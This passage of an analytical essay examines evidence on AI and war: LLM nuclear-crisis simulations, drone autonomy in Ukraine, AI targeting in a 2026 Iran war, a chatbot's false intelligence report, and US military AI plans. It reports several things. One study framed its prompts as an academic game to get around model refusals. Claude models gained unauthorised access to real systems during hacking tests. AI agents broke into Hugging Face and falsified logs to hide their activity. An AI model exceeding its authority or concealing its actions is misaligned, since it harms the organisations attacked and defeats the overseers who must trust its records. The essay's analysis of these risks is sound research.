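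AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the first figure, saying that models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, but the figure is a share of games, not of choices. The models made about 650 choices. Payne lists 28 at or above the level of a tactical strike that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also reached that level in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of choices. That is still alarming for a weapon that no state has used in war since 1945. But some of these choices were threats against cities rather than strikes, which are included because Payne ranks such threats above a limited nuclear attack.

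### Threats, credibility and the refusal to concede

Payne reports that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. He counted 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. The other 73% include cases where the opponent carried on as before, so not all of them were counter-escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, so the result largely reflects one model's empty threats. We would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they did so 15% of the time, for example, 27% would mean that threats helped.

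Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, but the three games in which models played themselves, on which this conclusion rests, do not support it. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other's threats as highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, but played all 40 turns without going beyond hinting that they were considering nuclear weapons. The copies of Gemini found each other least credible and reached the nuclear level first, on turn 1. Each pair also played a different scenario. Claude's game does show that credible threats do not guarantee peace.

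No model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. That could reasonably count as a withdrawal, so Payne's statement that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal is a little too strong.

The rules explain much of the rest, because they made refusing to concede sensible. A side that conceded would lose territory to any opponent that did not, and the players had no way to negotiate the kind of peaceful division that Fearon's models start from. The rules also measured the damage from nuclear strikes in lost forces and ignored dead civilians.

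GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, sometimes with the larger nuclear arsenal, because they expected it to hold back. But the game gave territory to whoever was more violent, so restraint was bound to do badly. The defeats therefore don't prove, as advocates of readiness could claim, that weapons deter nobody unless their owner seems willing to use them.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so, and opponents took the accidents as deliberate. Nothing in these games suggests that the models would have given a rival the benefit of the doubt, as Perroots did in 1983.

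### Arms control and proliferation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested a wider range of decisions with a simpler method. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios in which the model had to recommend one of a few fixed options to a named country. The team then changed the country and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers. Four of the models were from American companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick) and four were from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3).

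| Decision | Scenarios | What the models recommended |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 76 | A nuclear threat or strike in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers |
| Whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement | 25 | Refusal in 41% (ERNIE) to 72% (GLM) of answers |
| How strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme | 25 | Mostly the middle option, and the strongest in 9% at most |
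| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | Against, in at least 99% of answers |

Two of the five options in the escalation scenarios were nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option 40% of the time. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended a nuclear strike in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended one.

A model's restraint in a crisis did not carry over to arms control. Claude refused to cooperate with agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its crisis answers, more than any other model, but refused arms control 69% of the time. The format may exaggerate these refusals, since models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the team repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers,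 and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, as real negotiators usually do.

Differences between the tests may explain why models advised almost unanimously against seeking nuclear weapons but built up arms in Rivera and colleagues' simulation. The simulation used older models, which mostly added to forces they already had, as governments routinely do. Acquiring a first nuclear weapon breaks a strong international norm, and a yes-or-no question doesn't let a model recommend developing the ability to make one later. So a model might advise Japan not to seek the bomb, which would slow an arms race, and still advise the United States to reject limits on its arsenal, which would not.

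The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, officials who ask five times have about a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Anyone who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

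The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, the models on average chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be accurate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an analyst who used such a model to predict North Korean behaviour might not realise how much of the prediction came from the country's name.

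Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so their results can show how the models differ from one another but not whether any of them is more aggressive than a human adviser.

### How much depends on the game

GPT-5.2's results across several of these experiments show how much the set-up matters. It almost never recommended a nuclear strike in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, but it launched every time in the English-language tests in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026).

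Almost everything in Touchent's game favours launching a nuclear strike. The model advises a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest against a country without them. Launching wins immediately, retaliation is impossible, and the prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game because some models, especially Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. This framing can therefore change whether a model answers.

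Touchent also tested newer versions of Claude than Payne did. When prompted in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when it would otherwise lose, which resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning, but in none when Touchent gave it the same prompt in Japanese. The rate rose to 93% when it was told to write out its analysis in English, and was 37% when it was told to write it in Japanese with the rest of the prompt still in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

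*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduced the crisis to two choices, attack or do nothing, repeated until somebody attacked. With two players who did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war, nearly always in the first round. Letting them exchange non-binding messages lowered this to 42.5%, in line with Baliga and Sjöström's view that such cheap talk can help. Every game ended in war when the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, as did 81.3% of games with three players.

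Much of the increase in the last figure could arise simply because more players means more chances for one to attack, so it does not confirm that several great powers are more dangerous than two. If two players decide independently and 65% of games end in war, each attacks about 41% of the time. Three players who were no more aggressive would produce a war in about 79% of games. The payoffs also make this a poor test of the security dilemma. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, whereas in Jervis's Stag Hunt both do best when neither attacks. States with the game's payoffs would have a motive to attack even without fear, so the wars do not show that fear alone can cause one.

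Payne's prompts encouraged escalation more directly. In one scenario, Payne told each side that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, Payne told the rising power that backing down would confirm its subordination. Payne reports that models wrote about windows of opportunity closing in every game about a shift in power, and takes this as support for theories of preventive war. But Claude attributed the idea to its instructions, writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

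An earlier experiment, *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), varied this factor separately. It asked older models to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they favoured a military intervention. In the main test, with GPT-4o mini, high domestic support raised the rating by about 26 points and a good chance of victory raised it by about 23, while a closing window of opportunity had little effect in most scenarios. The choice of model had a larger effect than any of these, with average ratings ranging from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

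The same prompt can lead to different results. In the scenario that rewarded striking first, Claude began one game by returning its forces to their original positions, because its intelligence reports were only moderately reliable and acting on a mistake could start an avoidable war. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini reached all-out nuclear war by turn 4.

Models behave more calmly in more ordinary exercises. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same briefings and options that American students had received in simulated crises over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. But like the students, they chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

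The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. With three to six options for each decision, random choice would match 17% to 33% of the time, so the second round showed little sign of agreement beyond chance. Another group of students might not have matched the first one either. Past crises could provide a different comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, classifies its models' actions using the categories in a database of real crises and compares them with what governments did between 1945 and 2015.

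The same model can be restrained almost every time in one experiment and aggressive almost every time in another, so the absolute rates of aggression are weak evidence of what AI would do in a real crisis. A government would also give the model its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the model's recommendations. The evidence that AI advice is unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that it is more aggressive than human advice.

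### Would a government let AI decide?

AI Frontiers argues that scenarios in which AI decides on nuclear war are unrealistic because no government will give it that power. Enemies could feed such a system false data, and it would have no past nuclear war to learn from. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Chinese rules reserve the decision for the country's top leader. Politicians are also reluctant to give up the most important decision they could ever make. Militaries want AI to find and hit moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests published by the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

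These are good reasons to doubt that the United States or China would let a chatbot order a first strike. They are less convincing about automatic retaliation, because the Soviet Union built Dead Hand for that purpose even though its leaders were no more eager to share power. A weak state that expects an enemy to kill its leaders has the most to gain from such a system. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have committed in some form to human control. The Chinese procurement study covers only published requests, and a military would probably keep its most sensitive nuclear projects out of them.

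AI could also influence the decision without making it. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials overwhelmed with information will come to depend on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals with little thought. They base this concern on analogies with other fields and did not test it in their simulation. AI Frontiers replies that leaders will not blindly follow advice that contradicts their own judgement, which is plausible, but advice also shapes that judgement. In the earlier example, where a leader would strike first if the chance of an enemy attack reached 60%, an AI assessment that raised the leader's estimate from 50% to 65% would change the decision even if the AI recommended nothing.

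AI Frontiers expects AI to make nuclear war more likely through human decisions. It points to arms races, deception and misjudgement of rivals' strength, and manoeuvring missiles that could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Shorter warning makes it harder to share AI Frontiers' confidence in leaders' independence. A president with eight minutes left can still reject an AI system's recommendation, but has almost no time to check whether its account of the attack is right.

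## What war does to invention and control, from 1914 to the AI-assisted wars of 2026

Both sides in a real war change their weapons as they fight, whereas the weapons in a simulated crisis stay the same throughout. The critics' third claim is that nobody can predict these changes in a total war. A state preparing for such a war would therefore want AI broad enough to cope with any surprise.

The claim covers two kinds of pressure, which may affect invention differently. An army at war soon finds out what works, because the enemy exploits whatever doesn't. A government preparing in peacetime has to guess what will work, under pressure from rivals, budgets and deadlines. It has far more control over that pressure than over the pressure of war.

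### Gas, the atomic bomb and what planners foresaw

In 1899 Germany, France and Russia agreed at The Hague not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, and no army went to war in 1914 with a plan to use gas on a large scale. The German army turned to gas because the front had stopped moving and shells were scarce. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it, and on 22 April 1915 German troops released more than 150 tonnes near Ypres. The Allied line broke along several kilometres, but German commanders had treated the attack as a trial and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

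Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria had warned that the enemy would copy chlorine gas and could use it ten times as often, because the wind at the front usually blew from the west. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months after the German attack. Both sides issued masks and then looked for gases that were harder to stop. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, but it did not decide the war.

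The atomic bomb fits the critics' claim better. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, less than nine months before the war, so no government could have included a bomb in its rearmament plans of the mid-1930s. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that an aircraft could carry one. The United States then spent about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945. Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Germany was nowhere near having one and surrendered two months before the test, but the United States went on to use the bomb against Japan.

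Peacetime preparation can also produce radical weapons. The hydrogen bomb, the intercontinental missile and the missile submarine all came from preparing for a total war that never happened. These programmes took years, and each superpower could follow the other's tests, so the weapons surprised rivals less than Haber's chlorine cylinders did.

### Why wartime innovation is often slow

The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen gives reasons to doubt that war generally speeds up innovation. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he compared American and British military innovations in peace and war. He found that wartime innovation is hard because an organisation may have to discover that it has been measuring success in the wrong way, then collect different information and retrain its people while still fighting. By the time it has done this, the war may be nearly over.

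American submarines in the Pacific are one of his cases. Before 1941 their crews had trained mainly for cautious attacks on warships. The navy ordered them to attack merchant ships within hours of Pearl Harbor, but it took almost two years to replace overcautious captains and fix torpedoes that ran too deep or failed to explode. Submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

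Peacetime innovation was even slower. Rosen found that it took about a generation, because senior officers had to create careers for younger ones who practised a new way of fighting, then wait for them to be promoted. He also found that American forces rarely had good enough intelligence about future enemies to design weapons around it. They did better when they built prototypes and put off deciding what to buy in quantity. This approach can let a country prepare for a large war without guessing which weapons will win it.

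Rosen studied changes in how whole military services fight. A workshop can change a radio or a fuse without affecting anyone's career, so small inventions can come quickly even when an army adapts slowly. The war in Ukraine has produced a great many of them.

### How jamming pushed Ukraine's drones towards autonomy

Early in the war, Ukrainian volunteers began fitting explosives to small racing drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target. These drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and by late 2023 they were partly making up for a shortage of artillery shells. That December, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of one million for the following year. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025.

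A drone like this needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. To drown out these signals, both armies built jammers and put them on vehicles and in trenches. Drone makers switched to other frequencies, but the jammers soon covered those too. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London think tank, reported that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Even so, drones were causing most of Russia's equipment losses.

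Drones can avoid radio jamming by using a cable instead. In March 2024 Ukrainian specialists examined a captured Russian drone that trailed a hair-thin fibre-optic cable, which carried the commands and the video. The following winter Russian units used such drones against vehicles on the roads supplying Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. By the spring of 2025, about a year after the first sighting, both armies were using them in large numbers. The cable can snag, and the longer it is, the less explosive the drone can carry. Armies had steered missiles through wires since the 1950s, but putting a cable on a cheap racing drone and buying thousands of them was new.

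The other solution is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone tracks it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, but in July 2025 the company Auterion said it would send 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

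Jamming can make autonomy worth paying for. Suppose a drone costs $500 and an autonomous guidance kit adds $100. If nobody is jamming, a pilot might hit the target 70% of the time without the kit and 75% with it. Each hit then costs about $714 without the kit and $800 with it, so the kit is not worth buying. If jamming cuts the success rate without the kit to 15% but leaves the rate with it at 75%, a hit costs about $3,333 without the kit and still $800 with it.

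Strategists had predicted autonomous weapons for decades, and a few existed before 2022. But in Ukraine, much of the demand for them arose because armies had bought jammers simply to protect their own troops. In the system described above, the pilot still chooses the target. If jammers cut the link before the pilot has found one, the same cost calculation favours software that can choose a target itself. A government could therefore end up letting machines select whom to attack through a series of purchases that each looked sensible, without ever deciding in principle that they should.

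Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call Ukraine the clearest case of a war being used to develop and test military AI, and report that the war has cut development cycles from years to months. Russia's Lancet drones carry commercial Nvidia computing modules that recognise targets at the end of the flight. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, though that figure doesn't measure how many are hit. Neither side had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

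These inventions also spread to countries that are not fighting. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a learning community that trades battlefield lessons. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia uses Iranian drone designs in Ukraine, and the lessons improve the systems that Iran later gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

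Ukraine's experience therefore supports part of the critics' third claim. An informed observer in 2022 could have predicted that jamming would encourage autonomy, but probably not that fibre-optic cable would come into mass use first. This is a reason to be careful about stockpiling drones. If countermeasures halve a drone's effectiveness every six months, a drone that would have hit its target 70% of the time when new would hit about 4% of the time after two years in a warehouse. A country preparing for a long war would do better to keep factories and engineers that can change the design. Ukraine's engineers have mostly solved one narrow problem at a time, so the country would not need a single AI system that can handle every possible surprise.

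### Targeting at speed in the Iran war

In their 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI mainly to process information. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, the Maven Smart System combined satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications in one display. It could help identify targets, suggest courses of action, assess strike damage and draw up new target lists.

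The White House said the United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. By its count, these included 2,000 command centres, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. American forces reportedly hit more targets in the first four days than in six months of their campaign against the Islamic State.

These numbers show how intense the bombing was, but not how much AI contributed to it. Iran had fixed bases, radars and factories, many of which American planners had presumably identified years earlier, while the Islamic State had few such targets and often hid among civilians. To judge AI's contribution, we would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets the software had found first, and how often people rejected its suggestions. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, made the fairly modest claim that the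 systems sift through vast amounts of data in seconds and help leaders decide faster than the enemy can react.

Speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose it takes 10 hours to find and approve a target and 14 more to assign an aircraft, fly the mission and assess the damage. If AI does the first part in one hour, that part is ten times as fast, but the total falls from 24 hours to 15, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast.

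People also have to check the targets. If a proper check takes one person four hours, checking 340 targets a day requires about 113 people working 12-hour shifts. If software doubles the number of targets and the staff stays the same, each check can take only two hours. A person still approves every strike but has half as much time to notice a mistake. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a CNN source familiar with military policy as saying there was no real guidance on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly troops.

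A UN mission has since found grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran, and that the Iranian government committed crimes against humanity. These findings do not establish that AI was at fault, because a strike can be unlawful whether a program or an officer proposed it. To find out whether software contributed, investigators would need records of what it recommended and what its reviewers could see.

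A military that finds targets faster will also use up its munitions sooner if it attacks them all, which supports Karlin's argument that production matters even in a war that is limited for the stronger side. After the war, the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in production of Tomahawk cruise missiles, though the Australian Institute of International Affairs article acknowledges that there is no evidence that targeting software caused this demand.

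### A false report about a Chinese ship

Quick analysis also led to a false alarm that spring. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account. A special operations analyst gave the chatbot information from the ship's manifest, secret signals intelligence and public information. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI write this up as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report, found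 the error and called off the operation.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and other outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. An analysis in The National Interest, which Al Bayan summarised, dates the incident to 26 September, but that must be wrong because CNN published its story eight days earlier.

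One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". A boarding would certainly have caused a diplomatic crisis, but an earlier case suggests it might not have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China protested angrily but did not fight. However, China was much weaker then and had agreed to the inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded the ship during a war. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

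Even an accurate chatbot would raise many false alarms about something so rare. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and the chatbot flags 95% of those ships and only 1% of the others. Among 100,000 ships, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. A flagged ship would have about a 9% chance of carrying nuclear components. Commanders who read a normal-looking report without knowing how the analyst had reached the conclusion would probably have assumed a much higher figure.

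People caught the error, just as Perroots chose not to raise the alert in 1983. But according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them. Some intelligence officials also said the rapid adoption of AI was pushing analysts to work faster.

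That pressure came from peacetime competition as well as the war. In January, before the fighting began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up military use of AI and give AI tools to the department's three million personnel. He said he wanted to eliminate bureaucratic barriers and ensure that America leads in military AI. The war then made the consequences of any mistake more serious.

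### Has AI decided these wars?

There is little evidence that AI has decided the war in Ukraine or the Iran war. By early 2026, four years of rapid adaptation had not given Russia or Ukraine a decisive breakthrough. Cheap drones and constant surveillance had mostly helped defenders, by inflicting extremely heavy losses on massed armoured attacks. In the Iran war, the United States already had an enormous advantage in aircraft, missiles and intelligence before it adopted AI software.

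Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI should struggle in war. AI has succeeded most in commerce, where companies have plenty of data, many opportunities to train their systems and laws that everyone is supposed to follow. War is rare and confusing, and has no such order. Lindsay also expects automation to create more work for people, much as cars created a need for roads, repair shops and petrol stations.

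Ukraine fits only part of this theory. A long war on a fairly stable front generates a lot of data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone video. But the drones keep many pilots, technicians and engineers busy, as the theory predicts.

A very short total war would allow much less learning. Lindsay cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising on Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and that military software becomes reliable only because people keep repairing it in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks carrying the computers. A missile-defence system would have to work in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, with no time for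 repairs.

A strong objection to building AI to run an entire all-out war is that it would face real conditions for the first time in that war. A Ukrainian company can correct a faulty guidance program in its next batch of drones, but a system built to plan and command a war between great powers could be tested beforehand only in simulations and smaller conflicts. An enemy would have every reason to save its best deceptions for the start of the larger war.

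Perry World House's paper on AGI, published before the Iran war, considers how better AI might change warfare. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. This was a gamble, because the Allies could have cut off the advancing army if they had realised sooner. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. The paper also notes that any system giving one side an advantage becomes an obvious target. Even a very capable AI force would therefore need constant replacements, and could fight only as fast as factories supplied them.

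The paper concludes that military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how quickly it will matter. Some may already believe them. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the Iran war (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). He may have been exaggerating to win support for Chinese programmes. But if Chinese planners think the 13,000 strikes were due to AI, they have a reason to hurry even if they are wrong. An expert quoted in Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) expected the United States to keep using chatbots in its operations after Venezuela and Iran, so each new campaign may strengthen the impression that AI plays a key role.

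### Tests that reached real systems

The critics' fourth claim was about AI that acts outside human control. Security tests in 2026 produced some real examples of AI systems exceeding their authority. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were running without the safeguards used on Anthropic's released models because the company was testing how well they could hack.

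The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's first search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed it. A wider search of 481 million found no others.

The false instructions make it hard to judge the models' behaviour, because a model that believed them would have thought it was attacking a practice target. Anthropic has arranged for METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

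Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model intentionally had internet access. An incident caused by agents built with OpenAI's models may be more worrying. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

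The conditions in these incidents were close to those a military would create, though none happened in a war and none shows that an AI system was trying to seize power. Armed forces want AI that can break into networks, so they would have to remove safeguards that prevent it. They also run exercises constantly, and in 1983 the worry was that the Soviet Union would mistake one for an attack. In 2026, AI systems whose instructions described an exercise attacked real networks. If a military system did this to a Chinese or American network, the victim would see only the intrusion and might not believe that it was meant as an exercise.

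### Does war lead to hasty deployment?

Kempkey and colleagues consider how wars that aren't between great powers could contribute to catastrophe through escalation to a great-power war, terrorism or loss of control over AI. For escalation, they multiply the rate of smaller conflicts by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share in which attempts to de-escalate fail.

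They give no overall estimate, but invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose there are five new conflicts a year, great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 5% of those escalate, and de-escalation fails in 10% of the escalating cases. That gives 5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025 great-power wars a year, or one every 400 years. If AI raised each of the three percentages by half, there would be one about every 120 years. Several modest increases can therefore combine into a large one, although the calculation does not show whether AI will cause them.

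In their causal model of loss of control, a government that fears losing puts AI into service before anyone has tested it properly. It then gives the AI more information and authority, perhaps because the war has left too few officials and officers. Finally, the fighting makes it hard to notice that the system is misbehaving, work out which system is responsible, or get access to it and shut it down. They do not turn this model into a formula because they think the links are too speculative and numbers would suggest false precision.

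Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of the pathways they examined, and describe hasty deployment as "plausible but highly conditional". The argument assumes that safety measures substantially reduce speed or performance. If they also make AI more reliable, commanders have a reason to want them. A government at war might become more cautious about unpredictable systems, since a failure could lose it a battle. AI could also help inspectors monitor conflict zones with satellite images. The combatants would also first need access to AI capable enough to be dangerous.

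None of the 2026 cases includes every step in this model, from the pressure of war to an AI system that people could not stop. In the ship incident, people under pressure to work quickly relied on an AI system's conclusion without checking it, but the chatbot simply made a mistake and had no authority to act. The Claude and OpenAI models acted outside their authority, but in companies' tests rather than in a war.

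Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether these wars would add more pressure to deploy AI than ordinary competition will create anyway. If companies and governments would rush dangerous systems into use even in peacetime, refusing to prepare for total war would remove only part of the danger. That refusal could still keep those systems away from weapons and command networks, where a mistake like the ones in the 2026 tests would do the most harm.

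## What the great powers are building, saying and negotiating

A government fighting a total war would devote much of its economy to it, so military spending is a rough first check on whether any great power has mobilised for one. None has. In 1944 the United States spent more than a third of its national income on its armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 Ukraine spent about 34%, Russia 7.1%, the United States 3.4% and China 1.7%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its recommended discretionary budget the largest in American history in real terms, but notes that it is only 3.22% of GDP, substantially less than the Cold War average.

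A state can optimise for total war even on a small budget by choosing its forces for that purpose. To find out whether any state is doing this, we have to look at what governments buy and what they tell their own officials.

### America's "AI-first" force

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's six-page *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). In it he orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven projects to lead the effort. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Hegseth does not name China or say what kind of war the armed forces should be ready to fight.

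Several passages will worry anyone who accepts the critics' third and fourth claims. Hegseth describes military AI as a race with "dynamic and unpredictable innovation". He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to find a model's faults, given that Anthropic's first search of its own test records missed one of the cases in which its models had broken into outside systems.

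Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's aims match those of the people it serves. Hegseth does not define the word and may have meant something looser, but either way he is telling officials to accept more risk to move faster. Kempkey and colleagues expected a government to do this if it feared losing a war, but the United States was not losing one.

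The memo also makes it harder for the United States to reassure rivals in the way Patell and Guest suggested, by building AI that refuses to help crush other countries. Hegseth requires models without company policies that limit lawful military uses, and wants the phrase "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

Even so, little of this is optimised for total war. The public text contains no plan for AI that would keep fighting after losing contact with its commanders, and the armed forces could use most of the projects in a war of any size. Hegseth mentions classified annexes, which might contain more.

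### How much the United States will spend on drones

*Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the administration asked for $1.5 trillion for the Pentagon for fiscal 2027, 42% more than current levels. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which oversees drones and other uncrewed systems, would rise from $225.9 million to $53.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The Cipher Brief puts the request for the group at $54.6 billion, more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps.

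The real increase is much smaller than 240-fold, because the request combines money that used to be spread across the department. Edwards reports that all spending on drones and drone defences would triple, to more than $74 billion. The group would also have up to five years to spend its share. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it would buy heavily at first and then cut back, keeping production lines open without making too many drones. This would come close to the wide manufacturing base both sides of the debate want.

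Congress may not provide the money. The Pentagon wanted most of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. In October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion that way, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). By early December that route no longer appeared viable, Defense Daily reported in *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. But a Chinese planner who read the April request would have seen plans for an enormous build-up, and could not safely wait to see whether Congress would fund it.

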